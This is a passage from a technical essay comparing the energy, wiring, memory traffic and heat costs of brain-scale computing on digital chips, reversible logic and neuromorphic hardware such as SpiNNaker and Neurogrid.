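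The two energy figures also cover different functions. The brain's 20 watts support memory storage, learning and keeping cells alive, as well as signalling. Levy and Calvert, cited by Katti and colleagues, estimate that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, including 1.67 watts for communication and only 0.05 watts for computation. Like a digital chip, the cortex therefore uses far more energy to send signals than to process them.

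The energy needed for brain-scale computing depends mostly on how many operations a computer would need, and that number is very uncertain. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough, which half an H100 could perform using 350 watts. The top of his mechanistic range, 10¹⁷, would take 35 kilowatts. A data centre can easily supply either. Mead's argument from energy no longer shows that a machine with the brain's computing power needs a new kind of hardware, though it is still a good argument for new hardware in anything that has to run on a battery.

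### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which can be calculated by counting states. Carlsmith used this minimum in his limit method to set an upper bound on the brain's computing.

A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves only one possible state. The entropy of a system with *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature *T* they do so by absorbing heat of at least

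$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2 = (1.38 \times 10^{-23}) \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

at 300 kelvin, a warm room. An 8-bit operation on an H100 releases about 120 million times as much. It does erase many bits, because a gate with two inputs and one output usually loses information, but a multiplier has only hundreds or thousands of gates.

Thermal noise prevents a conventional chip from coming very close to the bound. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but heat always gives some electrons enough energy to cross it. The fraction that crosses falls exponentially as the barrier rises. For a transistor to carry a million times more current when on than when off, the gate has to change the barrier by at least *kT* ln 10⁶, or about 14 *kT*, per electron, which corresponds to about 0.36 volts at room temperature. Frank and Edwards attribute the practical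 limits on ordinary digital chips to these thermal fluctuations.

### How far ordinary digital chips can go

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much improvement remains. CMOS is the transistor technology of nearly all present-day digital chips. Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

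$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

Here *Q<sub>S</sub>* is the energy lost each time a transistor switches and *N<sub>T</sub>* is the number of switches per operation. In the second term, *C<sub>L</sub>* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes up per volt), *L* is the length of each wire, *N* is the number of wires charged and *V* is the voltage. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers might ever build:

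| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy lost per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 20 picofarads | 200 picofarads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The range for switching energy starts at about ten times Landauer's bound, to leave a margin for reliability. The range for the number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which takes about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in each clock cycle, so the low end is 30. The upper end allows for control circuitry and other overhead.

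Ho and colleagues also examined leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor when it is off. At the rates reported for older designs, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts. With transistors that have a raised, fin-shaped channel, the total would be about 0.01 watts, so they left leakage out of the final model.

They then drew random values from the ranges many times. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per operation. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as it does for a simple multiplying circuit. A 16-bit operation would then use 16 times as much energy, or 3.4 femtojoules, about 200 times less than on an H100. The uncertainty is wide, and in their summary Ho and colleagues put the remaining improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

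Most of the improvement would have to come from reducing the energy used in wires. Today's chips run at roughly 0.7 volts and have about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, with a capacitance of about 200 picofarads per metre. Moving to the middle of each range would cut this energy by a factor of 8 through lower voltage, 5 through shorter wires and 3 through lower capacitance per metre, or roughly 130 altogether. This is optimistic, since capacitance per metre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

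Frank and Edwards are much more pessimistic about the same technology. They expect the energy of an ordinary logic gate to fall by only about 2 times on the industry's official roadmap, which runs to 2037, and by perhaps another 4 times before thermal noise becomes a problem. The two estimates are less contradictory than they look, because Ho and colleagues' formula cuts the energy of wires by only 1.7 times when the roadmap's values are used. On the roadmap, voltage falls only to 0.6 volts, the spacing of transistors shrinks by a fifth, and capacitance doesn't change. The disagreement is therefore about how far engineers can improve on the roadmap, and there is little evidence yet that they can reach the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges.

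Katti and colleagues give a third figure, a lower limit for CMOS of around 100 femtojoules per operation, and cite Ho and colleagues for it. But that is about 30 times the limit Ho and colleagues calculated for 16-bit operations, and nearly 500 times their limit for 4-bit ones. The closest figure in Ho and colleagues' paper is about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, in a list of how much energy operations use in present chips. Katti and colleagues may have mistaken the energy use of present chips for a limit.

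*Efficient reservoir computing with memristors* (Marinella and Agarwal, 2019) is a two-page article about hardware for processing data that change over time. *Energy Efficient Deep Neural Network Processing* (Marinella, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) includes a chart adapted from it, which plots the energy of a "useful computation" from the 1940s onwards and has a region labelled "Digital CMOS Limits?". In a 2019 talk, *Neuromorphic Computing with Analog Nonvolatile Memory*, Marinella put the best accelerators at 500 to 1,000 femtojoules per 8-bit operation and asked whether they were nearing digital limits.

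The 100-femtojoule figure is thus more a guess about where the trend for whole chips would flatten than a result from physics, and chips have already reached it. Rubin's rating works out to 103 femtojoules per 8-bit operation and 51 per 4-bit operation. In their own table, Katti and colleagues list Intel's Loihi 2, a digital neuromorphic chip, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 femtojoules per operation.

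The estimates are easier to compare when converted to the power needed for Mead's 10¹⁶ operations or synaptic events a second. The figure below for Ho and colleagues comes from applying their scaling rule to 8-bit operations.

| Basis | Energy each | Power at 10¹⁶ a second |
|---|---|---|
| Best foreseeable digital chip, as of 1990 (Mead) | 1,000,000 fJ | 10 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 350 fJ | 3.5 kW |
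| Rubin, 8-bit (NVIDIA's ratings) | 103 fJ | 1 kW |
| CMOS floor (Katti and colleagues) | 100 fJ | 1 kW |
| Practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic (Frank and Edwards) | About 30 fJ | 300 W |
| CMOS limit, 8-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 0.85 fJ | 8.5 W |
| Brain (Frank and Edwards) | 28.6 fJ | 290 W |
| Brain (Mead) | 0.1 fJ | 1 W |

If Ho and colleagues are right, digital chips could in principle do 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second on less power than a brain uses. But their model includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and omits the energy needed to fetch weights from memory. A digital chip could approach the limit only by keeping its data very close to the arithmetic circuits, for example by being laid out like a neural network. GPUs in their present form therefore can't achieve all of the remaining improvement.

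The model does not cover analog computing. Marinella sketched a 100-watt chip with 10¹² programmable resistors, each doing a million computations a second. That allows 0.1 femtojoules per computation, the same as Mead's figure for the brain, and charging a very short wire to 1 volt takes only a tenth of that. Detailed modelling that included the circuits around the resistor array gave about 12 femtojoules per operation. The digital design in that comparison needed 2,718 femtojoules, more than 200 times as much. Digital chips have improved a great deal since then, and Rubin's figure of 103 femtojoules is only about 8 times the analog figure.

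### The dispute over wire losses

Wires account for most of Mead's first factor and most of the gain that Ho and colleagues foresee, so it matters whether wires can lose less energy. Jacob Cannell argued in an online essay on the brain's efficiency that the losses in present chips are already about as low as they will ever get. The physicist Steven Byrnes disagreed and explained why in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023).

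Cannell models a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long and holding one bit. Sending a signal means copying the bit from tile to tile, and each copy dissipates roughly Landauer's minimum energy. The model therefore gives a minimum energy loss per nanometre, which is similar to the loss in real chips.

Byrnes replied that a wire can carry a bit without overwriting others. When the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond, the signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises almost together along the whole length. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so there is nothing to overwrite. Landauer's bound applies to copying because copying reduces the possible combinations of two cells from four (00, 01, 10 and 11) to two (00 and 11). No such reduction happens along the wire, and Byrnes puts the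 fundamental minimum energy for moving a bit at zero, whatever the distance.

He instead attributes the losses in real chips to running the wires at the same voltage as the transistors. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the electrical noise on a wire. Chips use one voltage for both because that is by far the easiest way to build them. The energy rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose something like a million times more than they need to.

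Byrnes's explanation also predicts the losses in real chips, so agreement with those losses does not favour Cannell's model. A wire's capacitance per metre is around ten times the permittivity of free space, a physical constant, and a typical wire changes voltage for only about half the bits it carries. At 500 millivolts, this gives about 10⁻²⁰ joules per bit for each nanometre of wire.

Another participant in the discussion traced the tiles to papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov. They used tiles to describe a processor with switches packed as tightly as possible, where each switch has to pass its output to about four others. For long wires, they used the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

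Cannell answered that he regretted the word "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between energy, size and speed, and he accepted that larger carriers of information, such as electromagnetic waves, can use less energy per bit. He still thought it was a hard trade-off, because evolution and engineering had reached similar results. By his figures, the thinnest nerve fibres use about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, and insulated fibres use about 5 × 10⁻²¹, close to the energy use of copper wires on a chip.

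Byrnes is more convincing on the physics, since his account uses the standard equations for wires and noise and predicts the observed losses. In practice the two views are much closer, because a chip would need either billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch to use millivolt signals. Byrnes lists several candidates, including stacks of piezoelectric material (which turns voltage into mechanical strain and back), microscopic mechanical contacts and transistors based on quantum tunnelling. He thinks most are sound in principle but does not expect any to reach commercial chips soon. IBM researchers published a design for the piezoelectric converter and then appear to have dropped it.

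Cannell's figures for nerve fibres are the most useful part of the exchange for neural-network hardware. If they are roughly right, the brain's wiring uses at least as much energy as copper to carry a bit a given distance. A chip that copies the brain's layout would then be able to save energy on communication by sending signals less often or over shorter distances, but its wires would use no less energy per bit for each nanometre.

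### Reversible logic

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer loses information, so a computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards could avoid it. An AND gate cannot run backwards, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A gate that keeps its first input and replaces the second with the exclusive-or of the two loses no information, because applying it again restores the original pair.

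Saving energy also requires moving the electrical charge gently. In an ordinary chip, a wire of capacitance *C* connects abruptly to a supply at voltage *V* and later to ground, and the cycle turns all of *CV*² into heat. Adiabatic logic raises the voltage gradually. If a steady current charges the wire over a time *t* through a resistance *R*, the current is *CV*/*t* and the heat released is

$$I^2 R t = \left(\frac{CV}{t}\right)^2 R\,t = \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

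Charging over a time 100 times as long as *RC* therefore loses only a hundredth of *CV*². The circuit can later return the rest of the energy to the power supply, which has to store it for reuse, usually in a resonator where energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. The two ideas depend on each other because the circuit can lower a wire's voltage gradually only if it still has the information that determined whether the wire was high or low.

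The drawback is lower speed. Doubling *t* halves the energy of each operation, and because the chip also does half as many operations a second, its power falls to a quarter. As Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British reversible-computing company Vaire, explained to FirstPrinciples, two chips at half speed therefore do the work of one at full speed with half the electricity. Neural-network hardware likewise trades speed for parallelism.

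This exchange would lose money at recent prices, however. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If the chips in Earley's example cost that much, the buyer would spend another $30,000 to save $1,500. The slower chips would have to be very cheap, or electricity very scarce, for the exchange to be worthwhile. But Ho and colleagues note that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of making such chips, so a company that builds its own and avoids the seller's markup might judge differently.

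Frank and Edwards modelled the possible gains from adiabatic logic using the transistors in the industry roadmap for 2022 to 2037. For each generation, they searched for the voltage, switching speed and density of active gates that gave the most computing within a fixed power budget. At standard voltages, adiabatic logic did up to 21 times as much computing as conventional logic on the same power. When they also optimised the voltage, the advantage reached about 400 times in their preliminary results. But the largest gains came at very low power, around a hundredth of a watt per chip, and even the 21-fold gain was at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 86 for an H100. At such low power, each chip would do only a small fraction of a GPU's work.

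Vaire has built the most advanced test of reversible computing so far. In May 2025 the company said that initial tests of its components showed it could halve the electricity used for many computations (Kahn 2025, *Fortune*). Its first chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator. When the company tested the chip that August, it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder, which corresponds to a 29% saving, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors.

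These are Vaire's own measurements on very simple circuits. Earley told eeNews Europe that the team put most of its effort into the resonator and deliberately kept the logic, made up of adders and shift registers, simple and unoptimised. The second chip is supposed to compete with conventional designs on performance, power and area. The articles Vaire listed on its website for 2026, up to September, include no measurements from that chip. Frank, who has since joined Vaire, modelled gains of hundreds of times, but the hardware has so far shown a gain of 1.4 times.

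## Wiring, memory traffic and heat

A brain-scale machine can be impractical even if each operation is efficient, because wiring, memory traffic and heat can all grow faster than the number of units. Neural-network hardware reduces memory traffic by storing weights where they are used, but it needs far more wiring than a conventional chip. Stacking chips to shorten the wires makes the heat harder to remove.

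### Connections and shared wires

The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Mind in the machine*, so the average neuron has more than a thousand connections. These connections run in three dimensions, while a chip usually has one flat layer of transistors with a few layers of wire above it. Every wire that crosses the chip takes space from other wires.

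Boahen (2022), in *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, calculated how much difference the third dimension makes. Kwabena Boahen, a bioengineer at Stanford who trained in Mead's laboratory, gave each unit of a network one long wire that carries its output across the machine, plus one short piece of wire for each synapse. If a network has *M* units with *n* synapses each, the total amount of wire is

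$$W = M\left(W^{1/D} + n\right)$$

where *D* is the number of dimensions. Boahen assumed that wires fill the machine, so *W* is also its area or volume, and *W*<sup>1/*D*</sup> is the length of one side. With 256 units and 80 synapses each, a flat layout is a square 320 wire-widths on a side and contains 102,400 wire-widths of wire. A cube needs only 28,280. The flat version therefore uses 3.6 times as much wire, and 3.6 times as much energy if the energy of a signal is proportional to the distance it travels.

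In most neuromorphic machines, neurons share long wires instead of each having its own. When a neuron fires, the chip sends the neuron's address, a binary number, as a packet over the shared wires, and circuits at the other end look up which synapses should receive the spike. An address takes 20 bits on a chip with a million neurons and 37 bits in a machine with 86 billion. According to Scientific American's *Neuroelectronics Make Smarter Computer Chips*, the standard codes for sending signals between chips relied on precise coordination and did not work for irregular spikes. Boahen and others solved the problem only in the 2000s.

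If neurons fire once a second on average, a brain-sized machine produces 86 billion packets a second. That is about 0.4 terabytes a second, an eighth of what one H100 reads from its memory. But each spike has to reach more than a thousand synapses, and sending a separate packet to each would raise the traffic to about 460 terabytes a second. Designers can instead send one packet to each group of neurons that contains a target and copy it there, so the traffic depends on how scattered the targets are.

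Packets also have to wait for each other. A biological spike lasts about a millisecond, and a link that carries one packet every 10 nanoseconds can carry 100,000 in that time, so the delays seldom matter at the brain's speed. In a mind running 10,000 times faster, like the weak superintelligence that Bostrom described, a spike would last about 100 nanoseconds, and the link could carry only ten packets before it ended.

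Simpler synapses are easier to build in large numbers. Boahen's Neurogrid has a million neurons with an average of 5,000 synapses each, but the synapses cannot be adjusted individually, so the machine cannot model learning. Scientific American reported in 2013 that realistic synapses would need circuit elements about a thousand times smaller in area. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, were more optimistic and thought a brain-scale system "quite possible" with further research. But their efficiency estimates depend on communication being mostly local and spikes being infrequent.

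### Reading the weights

A language model with 8 billion weights of one byte each occupies 8 gigabytes (GB). It uses every weight to generate a token, and an H100's on-chip memory is far too small to hold them, so the chip has to read all 8 GB from its main memory each time. Its bandwidth therefore limits it to

$$\frac{3.35 \times 10^{12}}{8 \times 10^{9}} \approx 420 \text{ tokens per second}$$

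for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Reading the weights takes 2.4 milliseconds, while the 16 billion operations for the token take 8 microseconds at the chip's 8-bit peak. A program can exceed the limit only by getting more than one token out of each reading, for example by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together.

A larger batch shares each memory read among more users. With about 295 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the read, and the chip could in principle produce 124,000 tokens a second without slowing the output for any user.

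But each user also needs a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The chip reads this cache for every new token too. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh estimate the cache at 537 MB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for one of about 128,000. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so after loading the weights it has room for the caches of about 134 of the shorter conversations or 4 of the longer ones.

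| Users on one H100 | Data read per round of tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with a negligible cache | 8 GB | 420 | 420 |
| 295, ignoring caches | 8 GB | 420 | 124,000 |
| 134, with 4,000 tokens each | 80 GB | 42 | 5,600 |
| 4, with 128,000 tokens each | 77 GB | 44 | 170 |

Batching therefore works well for short conversations but poorly for long ones. Hardware that stores its weights in place would avoid reading the 8 GB, but it would still have to handle the caches, which differ for every user and grow with every token.

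Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The gap has widened less since then. A Rubin GPU reads 22 terabytes a second, according to specifications reproduced by Wccftech, or 6.6 times the H100's rate, and its dense 8-bit arithmetic is 8.8 times as fast as the H100's. The GPU could generate up to 2,750 tokens a second for one user of the 8-billion-weight model, but it would need a batch of about 400 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

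Reading memory also takes energy. Patel and Singh put it at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for every 8 bytes fetched from a separate memory chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those figures are for old chips and are too high for current ones. At those rates, an H100 reading memory at full speed would use 540 to 1,090 watts for the reading alone, but the entire GPU is rated at 700. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for the newest memory come to about 195 picojoules for 8 bytes. At that rate, reading 8 GB takes 0.2 joules, about 120 times as much as the arithmetic for one token at Rubin's rated efficiency. If 120 users shared each read and the caches were small, reading and arithmetic would use about the same energy.

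### Storing the brain's synapses

Moravec's allowance of one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses comes to 100 terabytes. If each processor were an entire silicon wafer with 44 GB of on-chip memory, holding them all would take

$$\frac{10^{14}}{44 \times 10^{9}} \approx 2{,}300 \text{ wafers}$$

On-chip memory is usually static random-access memory (SRAM), which is fast but takes up a lot of space because it stores each bit in a circuit of several transistors. The separate memory chips beside a GPU use dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor and fits far more bits into the same area.

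The same 100 terabytes of synapse data would fit in the DRAM of about 350 Rubin GPUs, which could read all of it 76 times a second. A brain whose neurons fire about once a second uses each synapse about once a second, so the GPUs would have ample bandwidth if a program could skip the silent synapses efficiently. The 40,000-GPU installation that NVIDIA describes has 12,000 terabytes of DRAM, enough for 120 sets of synapses this size.

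Other kinds of neural hardware need even more wafers. *Optoelectronic intelligence*, a proposal for neurons that communicate by light, estimates that a machine on the scale of the human cortex would need 10,000 wafers with a million neurons each. It estimates that the devices would use 10 kilowatts, but cooling could multiply the power needed by a thousand.

The AI chip makers Cerebras and Groq filled their processors with SRAM to avoid separate memory. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and that both companies later had to add DRAM. Chips with fast on-chip memory are still useful alongside GPUs, and NVIDIA's Rubin platform now includes a Groq product, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026).

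### How energy grows with size

Katti and colleagues argue that conventional machines will fall further behind as they grow. They write that the energy used to move data increases roughly with the cube of system size when memory and processors are separate, with the square when small memories are spread among the processors, and with the 3/2 power in three-dimensional stacks with sparse signals. Making a machine 1,000 times larger would then multiply that energy by a billion, a million or about 32,000, respectively.

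They cite Boahen for the 3/2 power, and his supplementary analysis derives both it and the square. If the long wires make up most of the total, the short ones drop out of his equation, leaving

$$W \approx M\,W^{1/D} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W \approx M^{D/(D-1)}$$

which is *M*² on a plane and *M*<sup>3/2</sup> in a cube. Doubling the number of units on a plane doubles both the number of long wires and the length of each one. In a cube, the length grows only by a factor of about 1.4.

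Boahen assumed that wires fill most of the space, that signals on wires use most of the energy, and that a signal's energy is proportional to the distance it travels. These assumptions are fairly safe. In a talk called *3D Silicon Brains*, he said that communicating a neuron's output takes 1,000 times as much energy as computing it, and a wire's capacitance grows in proportion to its length. The analysis also assumes that the same fraction of units sends signals however large the network becomes, and that every unit has a private wire across the whole machine, an assumption that is much harder to defend.

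Neuromorphic chips with packet routing send signals over shared wires instead of private ones. Boahen calculated that the energy of a flat chip with packets grows as *M*<sup>1.75</sup> log₂ *M*, which is less than with private wires for networks of more than about 200,000 units. A cube with private wires still uses less energy than either. For 86 billion units, a flat chip uses roughly 290,000 times as much energy as the cube if it has private wires, and roughly 20,000 times as much if it uses packets. Both factors ignore constants that could change them considerably.

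An ordinary layered network doesn't need wires that cross the machine either. If each layer has √*M* units and sends its output only to the next layer, an engineer can put the arrays for successive layers side by side on a plane, so each long wire is only about √*M* wire-widths long. The total then grows as *M*<sup>3/2</sup>, the same as in Boahen's cube. Language models pass signals forward from layer to layer in much this way. Boahen's exponents therefore apply better to networks with many long-range connections, as the brain may have, than to the networks that AI companies run today.

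The cube law for separate memory is the weakest of the three claims, and Katti and colleagues do not derive it. One way to derive it is to assume that *N* units have *N*² weights, and that each weight travels a distance proportional to *N* every time the machine uses it. But a GPU reads weights from its own adjacent memory, so adding more GPUs to a data centre does not increase that distance. GPUs mainly send each other the outputs of units, which are far fewer than the weights.

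Energy in a GPU cluster therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, just as it does in a layered network with local memory. Keeping weights in place can cut energy use by a large constant factor, especially at small batch sizes, but that factor does not keep growing with model size. Delay does become a problem in larger clusters. Ma and Patterson note that generating tokens on many chips requires frequent small messages, so latency matters more than link bandwidth.

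### Heat and sparse signals

A flat chip can pass its heat directly to a cooler across its whole face, but heat from inside a stack has to travel through the other layers first. If ten layers each produced as much heat as an H100 of the same size, and the stack were cooled only from the top, about 860 watts would have to leave through each square centimetre. *Beyond the Silicon Plateau*, a review of materials for future transistors, describes how the resulting hot spots increase leakage, reduce reliability and force the chip to slow down.

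In Boahen's cube of *M* units, heat grows as *M*<sup>3/2</sup> but surface area only as *M*. A cube with 100 times as many units would produce 1,000 times as much heat, so each square centimetre of surface would have to shed ten times as much. To keep the temperature steady, the fraction of units that signal must fall as 1/√*M*, and energy then grows only in proportion to the number of units. Katti and colleagues apply the 3/2 exponent to sparse signals, but Boahen derives it for dense signals, which would overheat a large stack, so they overstate the growth he predicts for sparse signals.

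Boahen's approach requires that only a tiny fraction of units be active at once. If a stack of 10,000 units could tolerate 50 active units in each layer of 100, a stack of 86 billion could still tolerate only 50 in each layer of about 290,000. Boahen told Stanford Medicine Magazine that about half the units in current AI networks respond to an input.

With so few signals, each one has to carry more information, and Boahen proposes encoding it in the order in which the signals arrive. A dendrite, or input branch, responds more strongly to signals that arrive in sequence from its tip towards the cell body than to the reverse sequence. Boahen modelled a stretch of dendrite that responds to only one sequence. A sequence of five signals, each from any of 1,000 neurons, is like a five-digit number in base 1,000, so there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences.

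The evidence for this is a computer simulation of one short dendrite, built from twenty segments, with spikes arriving 7 milliseconds apart. It needed nearly four times the sodium-channel density of an earlier model, though Boahen says this is well within the range for real neurons. He has not shown that a network of such dendrites could learn language. An early hardware version, *DenRAM*, uses resistive memory to delay and weight signals, but its designers left non-linear dendritic responses and on-chip learning for later work. Boahen hopes to run GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight language model from 2020, on a phone. According to Stanford HAI's *Brains Could Help Solve a Fundamental Problem in Computer Engineering* (2022), he accepts that this kind of computing may take as long to become practical as quantum computing, which by then had gone forty years without becoming practically useful.

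Conventional AI already uses a milder form of sparsity in software. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, according to Patel and Singh. At one byte per weight, reading fewer weights raises an H100's limit for a single user from about 70 to 260 tokens a second. All the weights still have to be in memory, and in a large batch different tokens go to different experts, so the chip reads most of the weights anyway.

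### Chip stacking since 1998

The industry adopted the stacking that Bostrom welcomed in his 1998 postscript, but mostly for memory instead of neural-network modules. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips connected by vertical wires through the silicon. In Ma and Patterson's table, a stack of the first generation, from 2013, had up to four chips, held 4 GB and delivered 128 GB a second. A stack of HBM4, introduced in 2026, has up to sixteen chips, holds 64 GB and delivers 2,048 GB a second. An H100 has five stacks of an earlier generation, and Rubin has eight of HBM4.

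These HBM stacks sit beside the GPU on a shared base that contains the wiring between them, so all their data still has to enter through the GPU's edges. The circuits that drive these connections take up tens of square millimetres, according to *DeepStack* (2026). Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell to about half its 2022 level by 2025.

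Putting the memory on top of the GPU would let data enter across the GPU's whole face. The Belgian research centre imec simulated this with four stacks of twelve memory chips on one GPU. The GPU reached 141.7°C, far too hot to work, compared with 69.1°C when the memory was beside it under the same cooling (I-Connect007, 2025). Changes to the stack, cooling from both sides and a slower clock lowered the temperature to 70.8°C. Halving the clock rate made each training step 28% slower, but imec still expected more computing from a package of the same size. Because these results are simulated, they show only that the heat problem may be solvable.

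Ma and Patterson of Google recommend stacking memory and logic for generating tokens. To limit heat, they would run the logic at a low clock speed and voltage, since token generation needs little arithmetic per byte read. This design resembles the slow, parallel hardware that neuromorphic engineers favour, but it is conventional and doesn't require spikes. Computing on the bottom chip of an HBM stack would cut power by a factor of two to three but wouldn't raise bandwidth. A custom stack with more vertical wires could raise both bandwidth and efficiency.

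They are less keen on putting processors inside the memory chips, though this comes closer to a neural layout. It could deliver 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for logic on a separate chip nearby. But programmers would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, whereas separate chips allow pieces about a thousand times larger. The processors would also have to run within a memory chip's tight heat limits.

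Turning the memory chips on edge is another way to get heat out, because coolant can flow between them. Long, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Upright DRAM on Logic*, modelled a processor with liquid-cooled blocks of upright memory on top. Each memory chip must get its power and exchange all its data through one edge. With the contact spacing manufacturers have demonstrated so far, the design reached 2.6 terabytes a second, compared with 8.9 for HBM beside the processor.

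## Machines built with millions to billions of artificial neurons

Several groups have built neuromorphic machines large enough to show how wiring, memory and power behave in practice. The largest, Darwin Monkey, has more than 2 billion artificial neurons and uses about as much power as one Rubin GPU. Some of these machines simulate parts of the brain at biological speed or faster, but their builders have not reported that they perform any cognitive task that conventional computers could not already do.

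In the table below, "real time" means that a second of simulated activity takes a second to run. Most of the capacity and power figures come from the machines' builders.

| Machine | Year | Builder | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Speed relative to biology | Largest task reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid | 2009 | Stanford | 1 million | 5–6 billion | Under 2 W | Real time | Simulated patches of cortex |
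| Sequoia (conventional supercomputer) | 2012 | IBM | 530 billion, in software | 137 trillion, in software | About 8 MW | 1,542 times slower | The simulation itself |
| TrueNorth, one chip | 2014 | IBM | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W | Real time | Deep neural networks, on a 64-million-neuron system |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | University of Manchester | Up to 1 billion (goal) | Set by software | About 100 kW | Real time | Cortex model with 77,169 neurons, run for 12 hours |
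| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 2022 | Heidelberg University | 512 | Up to 212,000 | — | About 1,000 times faster | *Pong*; handwriting recognition |
| Hala Point | 2024 | Intel | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 W maximum | Faster than real time, from its rated speed | Audio and video processing, on a single Loihi 2 chip |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | Zhejiang University | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 W | — | A language model based on DeepSeek |
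| SpiNNaker2 (JUBIS) | 2026 | Sparxity | Set by software | Set by software | — | — | Sparse solvers and machine learning |

### SpiNNaker's million processors

Many of these machines use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a voltage *V* that obeys

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - E) + R\,I$$

Here *E* is the resting voltage, *I* is the input current, *R* is the resistance of the cell membrane, and the time constant *τ* sets how quickly the voltage responds. Incoming spikes add to the current. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage resets. SpiNNaker solves this equation in software, while BrainScaleS uses physical circuits whose voltages follow it.

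SpiNNaker consists of 57,600 chips with 18 small ARM processors each, or just over a million processors in all. Each processor has 96 kilobytes of its own memory, and the 18 on a chip share another 128 megabytes, which hold the synaptic weights. The chips share no memory with each other and communicate only by sending small packets (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*).

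A timer starts each simulation step. Each processor then updates the voltages of its neurons and, for every neuron that fires, sends a packet with that neuron's address. A router on each chip looks up the address in a table and copies the packet to any of six neighbouring chips, any of the processors on its own chip, or both. When a packet arrives, the receiving processor interrupts its other work, fetches the weights for the source neuron's connections, and adds them to the inputs of the target neurons. Oliver Rhodes told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that the processor can sleep if no spikes arrive.

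The designers expected each processor to simulate about 1,000 neurons in steps of 1 millisecond. Mayr (2019), in *SpiNNaker 2*, put the capacity of the million-processor machine at around 1% of a human brain. The best-documented test used a much smaller network, a model of the cortex under 1 square millimetre of brain surface, with 77,169 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. Van Albada and colleagues (2018) reported in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* that this was the largest model yet run on SpiNNaker.

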